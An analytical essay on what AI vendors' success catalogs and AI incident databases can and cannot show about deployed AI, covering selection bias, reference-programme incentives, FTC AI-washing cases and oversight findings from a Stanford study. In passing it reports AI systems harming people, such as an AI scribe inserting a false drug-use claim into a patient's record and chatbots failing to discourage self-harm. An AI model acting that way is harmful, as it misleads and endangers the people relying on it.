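# Success catalogs and incident databases as evidence about deployed AI

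## What are success catalogs and incident databases?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, write software, transcribe medical appointments and drive cars. An AI deployment is a system at work for an organisation or the public, rather than under test. Two kinds of public record describe how deployments perform. A success catalog is a collection of deployments that its compilers chose because somebody reports that they worked. An incident database is a collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Harm means damage to people, property, rights or the environment in which an AI system played a part.

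A typical catalog entry is two sentences long. For example, Renner and Chaban (2024), in *1,302 real-world gen AI use cases from the world's leading organizations*, report that LUXGEN, a Taiwanese electric-car brand, put an AI agent on the messaging service LINE to answer customers' questions, and that the agent cut the human service staff's workload by 30%. Google is the provider because it supplied the underlying technology, and LUXGEN is the deployer because it put that technology to use.

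*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* includes Incident 1695, an example of an incident record. An Australian woman agreed to let an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes it up) transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe reportedly added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

Both entries are specific, and both outcomes mattered to the people involved. But to judge how likely either outcome is, a reader would also need to know how many firms tried a chatbot like LUXGEN's and how many appointments AI scribes transcribed without inventing anything.

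### Success catalogs

AI vendors publish the longest catalogs. Google Cloud, Google's business-computing arm, published a list of 101 entries on 12 April 2024. By 22 April 2026, Renner and Chaban's version had 1,302 entries in 11 industry groups. The list is openly promotional. Renner is Google Cloud's president of global revenue, and the introduction ends by suggesting that the reader's own project might appear in the next edition. The total counts entries rather than customers, and Uber and Rivian each have two under the automotive heading alone.

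Microsoft's catalog *AI-powered success* had more than 1,000 stories by July 2025. Microsoft groups them under four business aims, including better working lives for employees, and hopes readers will find one that "inspires your business transformation journey". Some entries give a figure, such as the average of 9.3 hours a week that educators at Brisbane Catholic Education reported saving, while others describe a firm that is still "exploring" the products.

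Neither company's list includes the number of deployments its staff chose from. The closest figure in Microsoft's introduction is that more than 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use its AI products. Renner and Chaban write that nearly all of the "thousands of organizations" attending Google Cloud's 2026 conference have AI in production. These are counts of customers, and a single customer may have dozens of AI projects, some successful and some abandoned.

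Research collections are much smaller. A Stanford University team, for example, assembled 51 cases of successful deployment. Such researchers want to compare cases rather than sell a product, but they too begin from projects that worked. Governments also produce casebooks, in which officials describe public-sector uses of AI for other officials. The UK government's AI Playbook of February 2025 is mainly a guide to using AI safely, but it includes such examples.

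### Incident databases

Three general-purpose databases matter most here. The oldest is the AI Incident Database (AIID), now run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), says work on it began in late 2018 and names aviation and nuclear power as its models. Those industries systematically record their failures to avoid repeating them, while AI companies had no shared record of theirs.

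Anyone may send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose *About* page encourages people to submit when in doubt. Human editors decide which reports qualify. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, is also by far the largest contributor, credited with 902 new incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the working definition, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be "alleged", editors can file an entry without establishing what happened. "Near harm" includes events such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where luck or circumstance prevented an injury. Editors put harms that have yet to occur or be detected in a separate class called "issues".

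The AIID's editors do not claim that the definition settles every case, because computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what counts as AI. The editors therefore accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive, as the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page explains.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that the AIID held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Atherton (2026) reports 148 new incident numbers from May through July, and by September the numbering had reached 1697. The database numbers incidents in the order they are filed, not the order in which they happened. For example, Incident 1690 concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. It appeared in September 2026, based on a news report from October 2022.

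The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and its first phase began in 2023. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

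At AIM, language models do the sorting that editors do at the AIID. They start with Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". A small model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated matter. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if most of them get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details, and helps to check whether AIM already has an entry for the event.

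The OECD's *AIM* is therefore much larger, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards listed at the start of December 2026. Three weeks earlier it listed about 18,935, so it gained some 28 entries a day. Many entries describe no harm that has happened. Of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in spring 2026, 5,312 were hazards, more than a third. One hazard from 1 December is a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could crash the prices of houses and gold.

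The third database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has the widest scope. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest project. People submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against the repository's criteria. AIAAIC especially seeks cases with demonstrable harm, but it does not require an injury and also seeks cases in which secrecy about a system fed a controversy or backlash. The only available count, more than 1,000 entries, comes from a notice by Jeremy Singer-Vine on beSpacific from 2024 or earlier.

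These differences in scope make the totals hard to compare. Uber's red-light runs are an incident in the AIID, but under the OECD's wording a near miss like that would more naturally be a hazard. AIM has roughly thirteen times as many entries as the AIID had in spring 2026, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more harm the OECD has found.

McGregor calls the AIID the world's "standard measure" of real-world AI harms. That is a defensible description of what people have documented in public, but it is too strong a claim about how much harm occurs for any of the three. The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview concedes that incidents in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the whole.

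### Value and harm are separate questions

Success catalogs record the value of AI deployments, chiefly to the deployer, such as hours saved, costs cut and customers answered. Incident databases record harm to anyone, including people who never chose the system. An AI scribe may save a urologist an hour a day and still put a falsehood in a patient's file. A deployment's value to its deployer is weak evidence about whether it hurts someone, so a table of value against harm describes the possibilities better than a single scale from good to bad.

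| | No known harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuable** | LUXGEN's customer-service chatbot. *Likely record: success catalog* | ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use every week and which sometimes responds badly to users in a suicidal crisis. *Likely record: both* |
| **Not valuable** | An office search assistant that staff stop using after three months (an invented example). *Likely record: neither* | AI systems that replaced workers and then did the job poorly. *Likely record: incident database* |

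The bottom-right cell comes from an AIM entry of November 2026. In a survey by the assessment firm SHL, 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI were later asked to come back because the AI had not performed as expected. AIM lists this as an incident because workers lost their jobs, not because the AI performed poorly.

The bottom-left cell has an invented example because these sources are unlikely to record a real one. Suppose a company buys an assistant to search its internal documents, finds that employees drift back to the old search box, and lets the licence lapse. This is a failure to deliver, meaning a deployment that brings too little value, so the organisation shrinks or abandons it. The vendor is unlikely to advertise a lost customer. An AIID editor would have to reject the case because nobody was harmed or nearly harmed, and the OECD's definition also excludes it. The AIAAIC comes closest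 to covering it, because a failed project can become a controversy, but a licence that lapses quietly causes no backlash. Yet for a manager deciding whether to buy such a system, this is probably the most relevant kind of failure.

### Rates, selection and missing cases

Estimating risk from the entries in a catalog or database requires a few statistical terms. Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur. Its unit depends on the system, such as miles for a self-driving car, decisions for a credit-scoring model, or conversations for a chatbot. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure.

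A rising number of harms does not by itself mean that a technology is getting more dangerous, because the rate of harm can fall at the same time. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, studied how often chatbots in the United States encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users seek support over them. They estimated about 2.4 million such failures in 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and about 4 million in 12 million in 2025. The number of failures rose by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

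No database catches every harm, which brings in the inclusion probability: the chance that a deployment or event of a given kind ends up in a given record. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates has a high one, and a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes has a low one. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw incident counts mix the willingness to report with the scale of use and the frequency of harm. In its simplest form the relation is a product:

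expected entries = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

In a hypothetical example, AI scribes transcribe 10 million appointments a year and make a harmful error in one of every 10,000, causing 1,000 harms. If one in 200 of those harms reaches an incident database, the database gains five entries. If it gains ten the following year, we can't tell from the count alone whether clinics doubled their use of scribes, the scribes became twice as error-prone, or journalists covered twice the share of harms.

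The base rate is the share of all deployments, listed or not, that fail or cause harm. Unlike the harm rate, it counts each deployment once. A chatbot that harms one user in a million has a very low harm rate, but with enough users it will almost certainly harm someone and so count toward the base rate.

A success catalog barely constrains the base rate of failure. If a vendor has 10,000 customer deployments and publishes 1,302 of them, all real successes, the other 8,698 might all have succeeded or all have failed, so the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 87%. Publishing another 300 successes would only lower the maximum to 84%.

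Anyone who reads the catalog as a picture of all 10,000 commits survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection while ignoring those it removed. The standard illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University who studied damage to military aircraft that had returned from combat in the Second World War. In the popular telling, officers wanted to add armour where the returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald saw that the missing planes had been hit elsewhere, above all in the engines, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had few holes.

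Popular versions of the story usually leave out that Wald's calculations depended on knowing how many aircraft had gone out and how many were missing. A success catalog lists only deployments that worked, and an incident database lists only the failures and near misses that somebody reported. Neither includes the total number of deployments, which is the equivalent of Wald's count of aircraft sent out.

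## How does a deployment become a published success?

Companies shopping for software like to hear from companies that already use it, so vendors pay staff to find satisfied customers and write up their experience. Vendors are open about the commercial purpose. *Helping shorten sales cycles by presenting real business success stories*, an old IBM leaflet for its business partners, cites a 2001 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 62% of companies called references from industry peers the most critical factor in choosing an IT provider.

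GitLab, which sells a platform for writing and releasing software, has a public staff handbook that explains its procedure for making these stories. The procedure covers GitLab's software in general, not AI in particular, and the pages date from June 2024 or earlier. They are still useful because they show each step at which a deployment can drop out.

### From customer to published story

Sales staff nominate customers they think have a good story, and customers can also volunteer through a web page. According to GitLab's *Customer Reference Program*, staff review volunteers monthly and ask each account's manager about "customer sentiment and appropriateness", so an unhappy customer who volunteers can be screened out. This first selection happens before anyone has measured a result.

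Some sales deals include a case study. GitLab's *Customer case studies* tells staff to meet such a customer early, agree on the metrics it is willing to track, and follow up after three and six months. This design is better because the customer commits before anyone knows how the deployment will turn out. The stories would be a fair sample of the customers who signed such deals if GitLab published all of them, but the handbook has no step for publishing a disappointing one.

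Next, before the main interview, a GitLab employee sends the customer a spreadsheet of possible metrics. GitLab's *Customer Insight Page* tells the employee to explain that "we only need 3 metrics that show improvement". The handbook suggests seven, most of them worded as improvements, such as fewer bugs and fewer hours of administration.

Choosing figures this way can make a useless product look good. Suppose a tool has no effect, and each of the seven metrics is as likely to improve as to worsen. If the metrics move independently, the probability that at least three improve is 1 − (1 + 7 + 21)/128, or about 77%. Real metrics tend to move together, so the true figure would differ, but many customers would still have three improvements to report.

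The interview questions also favor positive accounts. GitLab's staff ask about the "negative consequences" of the customer's previous tools and the "positive business outcomes" of GitLab. A few questions, such as what users say about GitLab, leave room for criticism, but none is about what got worse after the switch.

The customer then corrects the transcript, a writer drafts the story, and GitLab's staff edit it. The customer approves the final version and signs a permission form, and GitLab aims to publish within five working days of approval. Customers who agree to a blog post get a gift. If a customer has no figures, GitLab still allows a story and suggests describing broader results, such as "increased collaboration".

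Customer approval probably makes the stories more accurate, since a company's lawyers are unlikely to sign off on an invented number. It also lets the customer veto anything embarrassing, and GitLab can do the same because it decides what goes on its website. Both companies would have to approve a sentence such as "the assistant gave wrong answers for the first two months."

### What each side gains

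The analytics company SAS (2016) published the terms of its customer reference programme. The customer gets publicity, contact with SAS's executives and developers, and a chance to meet "successful peers". In return, SAS gets case studies, conference speakers, and customers who will talk to industry analysts or take calls from prospective buyers. Customers make no fixed commitment, and SAS promises to let them review and approve anything about them before publishing it.

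SAS also offers to help customers promote their work "for internal recognition". The person a vendor interviews may well be the manager who chose the product, and that manager has a career reason to call it a success. Even an honest manager who believes in a project will remember the hours it saved more readily than the hours colleagues spent correcting it.

One set of Google's cloud contract terms for US government customers requires prior written consent for testimonials (Google, 2019). The terms also commit both sides to announce that the customer has joined Google, on an agreed date within six months of the contract taking effect. A customer may be able to launch a chatbot in that time, but would have little time to learn whether people keep using it.

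Prizes give customers another reason to publicize their successes. Google Cloud's *Customer Awards Guidebook* (2023) requires entrants to have had "demonstrable success" in the previous 12 months, and offers winners press materials and a prominent place on Google Cloud's website. Google employees may enter on a customer's behalf if they notify the customer first. At least two judges score each entry independently, but they assess only the information and materials in the application, so they select the most impressive accounts without verifying them.

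Some vendors offer price cuts or free products in return for a reference. One critic told IT World Canada that this "corrupts the value of the case study". A customer from Suntech Optics, quoted in the same article, had received no discount and said the vendor "just asked us for the truth". Readers of a catalog usually can't tell whether a customer was rewarded for an entry. Mowry (2025), in *150 of the latest AI use cases from leading startups*, a Google Cloud list that feeds into the main one, encourages startups that want to "join their ranks" to enter a Google programme that offers credits. Some companies on the list may therefore be receiving help from Google, though this doesn't show that Google pays for stories.

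Many satisfied customers never appear in a success catalog. Gartner's *How to Maximize Customer Reference Outcomes as a Tech CEO* (2024) found that many decline to be references because they expect a lot of work, including getting approval from their internal teams. A bank whose AI works well may decline because its legal department would take months to approve the text. Many successes, like failures, are therefore unlikely to be included, so a company's absence from a catalog is poor evidence that its deployment failed.

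### What the Google Cloud list contains

The 1,302-entry list by Renner and Chaban shows what this kind of process produces. Since the list is promotional, the useful test is how much an entry lets a reader check. The section headed "Automotive and Logistics" has 44 entries, and a hand count of the April 2026 edition gives these results:

| What the entry includes | Entries out of 44 | Clearest or nearest example |
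|---|---|---|
| A figure for a result | 9 | Toyota saved over 10,000 working hours a year |
| A numerical baseline | 1 | Moglix, before and after |
| How long the system has been in use | 0 | BMW's improvement came "within a few days" of installation |
| Any error or harm | 0 | None |

The count of nine is generous. It includes a billboard campaign that produced more than 6,000 headlines and a car-parts maker, Valeo, where AI generates more than 35% of the code. Those figures describe output and use, and neither establishes a benefit. Including improvements described in words rather than numbers, such as tasks that went from "days to seconds", would add two entries and raise the count to 11. One of those two, about the transport company Routematic, describes a move to Google's cloud servers and doesn't mention AI.

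The strongest entry concerns Moglix, an Indian platform that connects manufacturers with suppliers. Moglix used Google's AI to find vendors and reports that its sourcing team's efficiency rose "from about INR 12 crore to 50 crore per quarter" (120 million to 500 million rupees). The entry names the company and gives quarterly figures from before and after it used the AI, but it is unclear what the rupees measure, which quarters Moglix compared, and how much the business would have grown without the AI.

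At the other extreme, the software company Kinaxis "is building data-driven supply chain solutions to address logistics use cases". The entry lists some of those uses, such as planning and automation, but gives no result or customer, so it's hard to say what would count as failure.

The missing durations matter most for the largest claims. Elsewhere in the list, the Indian company Valiance reports that an AI system for spotting dangerous wildlife cut human deaths from 57 to zero in areas with about 5 million people. This is one of the most valuable deployments in the catalog if the zero covers several years, but much weaker evidence if it covers a quiet month.

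Some entries outside the automotive section do hint at a system's limits. Banglalink, a mobile operator in Bangladesh, reports that 4% of its chatbot's customer interactions need a person. In a survey at the American operator Verizon, 74% of users said Google's Gemini saved them time, which means about a quarter did not say so. Neither figure is an error rate.

### Plans, projections and old entries

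Several entries describe work still under way. The delivery company UPS "is building" a digital model of its distribution network, and Valeo "is deploying" Google's AI tools to its 100,000 employees. Others report forecasts. AI agents at NoBroker, an Indian property platform, are "projected" to handle 25–40% of future calls and save customers $1 billion a year.

Microsoft's catalog mixes results and forecasts too. Twelve applications at the satellite company EchoStar are "projected to save 35,000 work hours". The insurer Markerstudy reports saving 56,000 hours a year, but this total was not measured directly. It is an estimate that multiplies roughly four minutes saved per call by 840,000 calls, which is reasonable if the four minutes hold for every kind of call.

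A later edition could replace a forecast with a result if someone went back to check. That doesn't seem to have happened for NoBroker. Mowry published the same projection in October 2025, and the April 2026 list repeats it word for word. More than six months later, readers still can't learn what share of calls the agents handle.

The introduction to Google's list also gives no rule for removing a deployment that has ended. Renner and Chaban mark new entries with an asterisk and count 301 of them. The list had 1,001 entries in October 2025, and adding 301 gives exactly the later total of 1,302. If these totals are accurate, Google removed no entries. An entry probably records that a deployment looked successful when somebody wrote it up, and stays on the list even if the deployment ends. All 1,001 earlier deployments may still have been running, but that would be remarkable for any kind of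 software.

### The case for the lists

Vendors can fairly reply that this is too much to expect of a marketing page. Mowry hopes the startup list "serves as inspiration for your own work", and Microsoft presents its collection for much the same purpose. A logistics manager who wants ideas doesn't need a failure rate, because a list of 44 things that other transport companies have tried is useful even if a third of them later failed.

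Named customers also make the stories better evidence than most advertising. GitLab allows anonymous stories and gives the example of "a large international financial services company" that cut the time to build its software from an hour to ten minutes, a claim no outsider can check. LUXGEN is named in a story claiming a 30% cut in its service staff's workload, so its employees, competitors and local journalists can dispute the figure, and LUXGEN would share the embarrassment if it were false. Outsiders could later test claims by the payments company Klarna and the restaurant-technology company Presto about their AI because both companies had made them under their own names.

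A specific entry from a named customer is decent evidence that a deployment of that kind can work, at least for a while and by the customer's own account.

### What the law adds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over false or exaggerated marketing claims about AI, known as "AI-washing". Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, and success catalogs also address business buyers.

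The deception alleged in the thirteenth case, from May 2026, was crude. CMG Media Corporation and two smaller firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleges that the firms collected no voice data and instead resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Under the proposed settlements, they would pay a total of $930,000.

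The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, concerned the company's claim of 98% accuracy. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, the National Law Review reports. Guessing would be right about half the time if the text were evenly split between human and AI writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the product's accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. A similar standard for success catalogs would pressure vendors to keep records supporting figures such as LUXGEN's 30%.

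Penalties can be small in practice. Air AI, which the FTC accused of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn with its products, agreed to an $18 million judgment. According to CFO Dive, its operators will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. In all three cases, sellers made claims about their own products that the FTC could compare with what buyers received, but it has much less to test in a vague customer story.

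The FTC has narrowed its approach to AI since 2025, but it still pursues companies that make false or unsupported claims about what their AI can do. In December 2025, it withdrew an order against the writing tool Rytr, concluding that the mere possibility of users writing fake reviews with the tool did not make it unlawful (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

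None of these cases created a duty to publish failures. An omission can be deceptive if it makes a statement misleading, so a vendor that called its 1,302 stories typical of all its customers would be taking a legal risk. Calling them examples is much safer. The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 makes a similar distinction for errors. As DiResta explains, a company may break the law if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are, but a wrong output is not necessarily a violation. The 44 automotive and logistics entries give no error rates, so the FTC could not call them false on that basis.

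## What can success stories teach about failure?

None of the 44 automotive and logistics entries in Google's catalog describes a failure, but the list could look the same even if most such projects failed. Simple algebra shows what else a reader would need to know to calculate a failure rate from a catalog.

### Why a catalog hides the failure rate

Let p be the base rate of failure, and let f and s be the inclusion probabilities for a failure and a success. Of all deployments, a share pf are failures that reach the catalog and a share (1 − p)s are successes that reach it. The failing share of the catalog is therefore:

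pf / (pf + (1 − p)s)

If a vendor never publishes a failure, f is zero, and the expression is zero whether p is 10% or 80%. In practice, the catalog probably includes a few failures, for example because a customer's manager exaggerated. The table gives the failing share of the catalog under three assumptions about f.

| True failure rate (p) | f is zero | f is a thousandth of s | f equals s |
|---|---|---|---|
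| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.4% | 80% |

Under the middle assumption, a catalog of 1,302 entries would contain about five failures if 80% of deployments fail, and probably none if 10% do. Readers would struggle to spot those five failures because the vendor would have described them as successes.

Even an audit of the catalog wouldn't establish the true failure rate. Suppose an auditor checks 100 entries and finds that one of them failed. If successes are 10 times as likely as failures to get into the catalog, the true failure rate is about 9%. If they are 400 times as likely, it is about 80%. The catalog doesn't show which ratio is right, though the vendor could work it out from its customer records.

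### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Managers mostly read success stories for advice, and missing failures distort that advice too. Companies learn by watching other companies, but they can only watch the ones that survived, and business books concentrate on the best of those. In *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell showed that a risky practice can seem to improve performance in such a sample even if it has no relation to performance among all the companies that tried it.

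Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, while conservative ones end up near the middle. Once the worst performers go out of business or change course, the companies still following a risky strategy are mostly the ones it made rich. Denrell found that the same distortion can make deciding with little information look better among survivors than careful research, and putting most of a company's resources into one thing look better than diversification.

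Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004), who profiled the research for Stanford's business school. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought a founder would need the same traits to "fail spectacularly", since a persistent and persuasive person with a bad idea loses far more of other people's money. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

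Hindsight adds to the problem of missing data. Denrell argues that people describe the same decision as visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Whoever writes an entry in a success catalog already knows the deployment worked, so they will probably make letting a chatbot answer customers unsupervised sound bold.

### What the Stanford study found about oversight

Stanford's *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) is the most careful collection of AI successes so far. It covers 51 deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries, and draws on internal documents and at least one hour-long interview with each company. To qualify, a system had to be running stably in production, teams had to have relied on it for at least three months, and it had to have a measured benefit and room to expand. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their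 stories as they could check LUXGEN's. The criteria are much stricter than a vendor's, but they exclude every project that failed and never recovered.

Pereira and colleagues sorted the cases by how people supervised the AI. In "escalation" deployments, the AI did at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only exceptions or a small sample. In "approval" deployments, a person checked every output before anyone used it. The median productivity gain was 71% with escalation and 30% with approval. This result bears directly on safety because a manager could easily take it as a reason to stop checking every output.

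Selection alone could produce that gap. In the following example, all the numbers are invented except the two medians, 71% and 30%.

| | Cautious: people approve every output | Risky: people review only exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments started | 100 | 100 |
| Results | All gain 30% | 40 gain 71%; 60 gain about 3% and close |
| Average gain across all 100 | 30% | About 30% |
| Deployments a success study can find | 100 | 40 |
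| Median gain in the success study | 30% | 71% |

The two practices are equally good on average, but the risky one looks more than twice as good in the success study. If the 60 closed projects had each reduced productivity by 10%, the risky practice's average gain would be only 22%, but every figure in the success study would stay the same.

This doesn't show that selection caused the Stanford gap. To find out, somebody would have to count the escalation projects that companies started and abandoned.

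Pereira and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the gap may partly reflect the tasks. Companies tend to use escalation for high-volume work where mistakes are easy to reverse, and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Their breakdown by business function supports this. Field service and clinical documentation typically used approval and had average gains of 80% and 66%, while claims processing typically used escalation and gained 50%. The results also depend on how deployments are categorized. In a separate classification by level of automation, the median gain was only 40% for a group defined almost the same way as escalation, in which the AI does more than 80% of the work and people review only exceptions or final outputs.

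Pereira and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, for high-volume and recoverable tasks, organisations that gave AI more autonomy "achieved dramatically better results". To support that claim, they would need to compare both kinds of oversight on the same tasks and include the projects that closed.

Some of their other findings have no comparison group. Every project whose development method they could identify was iterative, meaning the team started small and expanded in steps. Working this way may be good advice, but abandoned projects may have been just as iterative. Denrell teaches students the same lesson with the example that all successful executives brush their teeth, which doesn't distinguish them from unsuccessful ones.

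### Did security kill any projects?

Pereira and colleagues also report that security requirements did not end any of the projects they studied. This finding is based on the 12 cases with complete data. In each case where security requirements caused obstacles, the same requirements later let the company use AI on sensitive data.

The study included only working systems, so none of its 12 cases could be a project cancelled over security. The count of cancelled projects would be zero whether security ends 1% of AI projects or half of them. Twelve cases would be too few even without this problem, because if 22% of all projects were cancelled over security, a random sample of 12 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

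The earlier attempts that companies described in the interviews are more informative. Pereira and colleagues list legal or compliance teams blocking the project as a cause of failure in 18% of cases, with symptoms such as months of waiting for approval. These objections often concern the same data as security requirements, though the two are distinct. All of these companies eventually got a system running, so the study would not include a company whose lawyers never dropped their objections.

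Pereira and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss messy data, warning that their sample "likely underrepresents cases where data quality proved insurmountable". The same warning applies to their security finding.

Still, the cases show that strict security and useful AI can coexist. One large American bank prohibited software outside its own firewall, which ruled out cloud-based AI. Its team built a system that replaces the names, account numbers and dollar amounts in a customer's message with fake ones. A cloud model identifies the customer's request, and the bank puts the real details back before replying. Another bank could copy this design without knowing how many banks had tried and failed.

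### What successes are good for

The bank shows the strongest use of a success story, which is to prove that something is possible. If people say that a heavily regulated bank can't use cloud AI with its customers, one true counterexample refutes them, no matter how the researchers found it or how many others they left out.

A detailed case also describes the conditions behind a success. One logistics company in the Stanford study receives more than 100,000 invoices a year by email, fax and phone. Before the AI could handle them, staff had to cut 750 overlapping invoice templates to a few hundred, and experts had to correct thousands of the AI's outputs. The company then reduced the invoice team from seven people to two. The AI's accuracy was 85%, and the company's president said 80% would have been enough. If the figure means that 85% of invoices went through correctly, at least 15,000 a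 year did not. Someone considering a similar system would learn more from this case than from any of the 44 entries in Google's automotive section, because the case includes both the preparatory work and an error rate.

Case studies of successful deployments can describe safeguards. Doctors at one healthcare company's client hospitals approve every AI-written note before it enters the medical record. A professional services firm ran questions through two separate AI systems and trusted an answer only if both gave it. Such accounts show which safeguards were in place when a deployment went well, but not whether it would have gone as well without them.

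The most interesting use of success stories is to find failures that no public record contains. Pereira and colleagues asked every interviewee about false starts and abandoned pilots, and found that 61% of the successful projects followed at least one failed attempt. An executive at a food delivery company guessed that "probably 90% of the pilots and tests fail".

One of these failures happened at a translation company that wanted AI to screen job applicants. The first attempt failed because the team hadn't accounted for bias in the screening and expected AI to fix a broken recruiting process. The chief executive led the second attempt, in which the company mapped and fixed the process first and the team concentrated on the recruiters' worst problems. The second system took about a month to build, and the time needed per role fell from three hours to three minutes.

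Comparing two attempts at the same company gives better evidence than comparing different companies, because the staff, the customers and the task are largely the same. It also partly answers Denrell's objection, since the sample now includes the failure. But three things changed at this company between the attempts, and the available AI models had probably improved too, so it's hard to tell which change made the difference.

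The recovered failures also come only from companies that tried again and succeeded, so 61% is not a failure rate. Companies that gave up may have had different problems, such as AI that kept making mistakes. Pereira and colleagues write in the foreword that, between companies, "the difference was never the AI model", yet they list broken or immature technology as a cause of failure in 16% of cases. Every company in the study eventually found technology that was good enough, so it's not surprising that their executives remember it as the easy part.

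### The argument from safety science

Some safety researchers argue for studying what goes right. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts the traditional goal of having as few things as possible go wrong, "Safety-I", with an alternative, "Safety-II", which aims to have as many things as possible go right. People in a complex workplace such as a hospital constantly adapt how they work. The paper argues that this variation produces both the successes and the failures, so anyone managing safety has to understand both.

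Medicine offers some support for studying successes. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, a 2025 review of Safety-II methods in healthcare, reports that between 3% and 16% of hospital patients are harmed by their care. An investigator who looks only at harm therefore ignores how most patients avoid it. The review adds that staff often don't report incidents, partly because they expect blame. In *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (2018), Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh acknowledge that few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm despite major investment in patient safety, but they ask whether that is reason enough to abandon learning from errors.

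In a Safety-II study of an AI scribe, researchers might spend an ordinary week in a clinic watching what doctors do with its drafts. They could see which notes the doctors read closely, which they skim, and how they catch an invented symptom before signing. If a doctor deletes the error, it is unlikely to reach an incident database, and a vendor has little reason to mention it in a success story.

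Engineers dispute the theory's account of their own field. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that Hollnagel's "Safety-I" bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later paper with the same main title, *Safety III* (2026), specifies that every industry has mainly emphasised preventing accidents, not analysing them afterwards. Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, finds no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II has affected safety at work, and considers its methods to be Safety-I under another name. That is a serious objection to replacing incident reporting with Safety-II, but Hollnagel doesn't propose this. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, he presents the two approaches as complementary.

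Even if Safety-II is right, it gives little support to success catalogs. Hollnagel and colleagues want to learn from everyday work, most of which is unremarkable, whereas vendors pick exceptional results for their catalogs. Their central idea is also close to Denrell's. If the same habits produce both successes and failures, a list of successes can't show which habits are safe.

### The dispute over the 95% failure claim

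In August 2025, a statistic about failure spread much further than any success catalog. Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Other outlets shortened this to "95% of AI pilots fail", and the story contributed to a fall in US technology shares.

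The number came from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, a group with links to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Their main result follows organisations from first interest to success:

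| Type of AI tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% figure covers every organisation outside the bottom-right cell. A task-specific tool counted as successful only if users or executives had said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. But in their summary, Challapally and colleagues write that 95% of organisations "are getting zero return", which is a much stronger claim.

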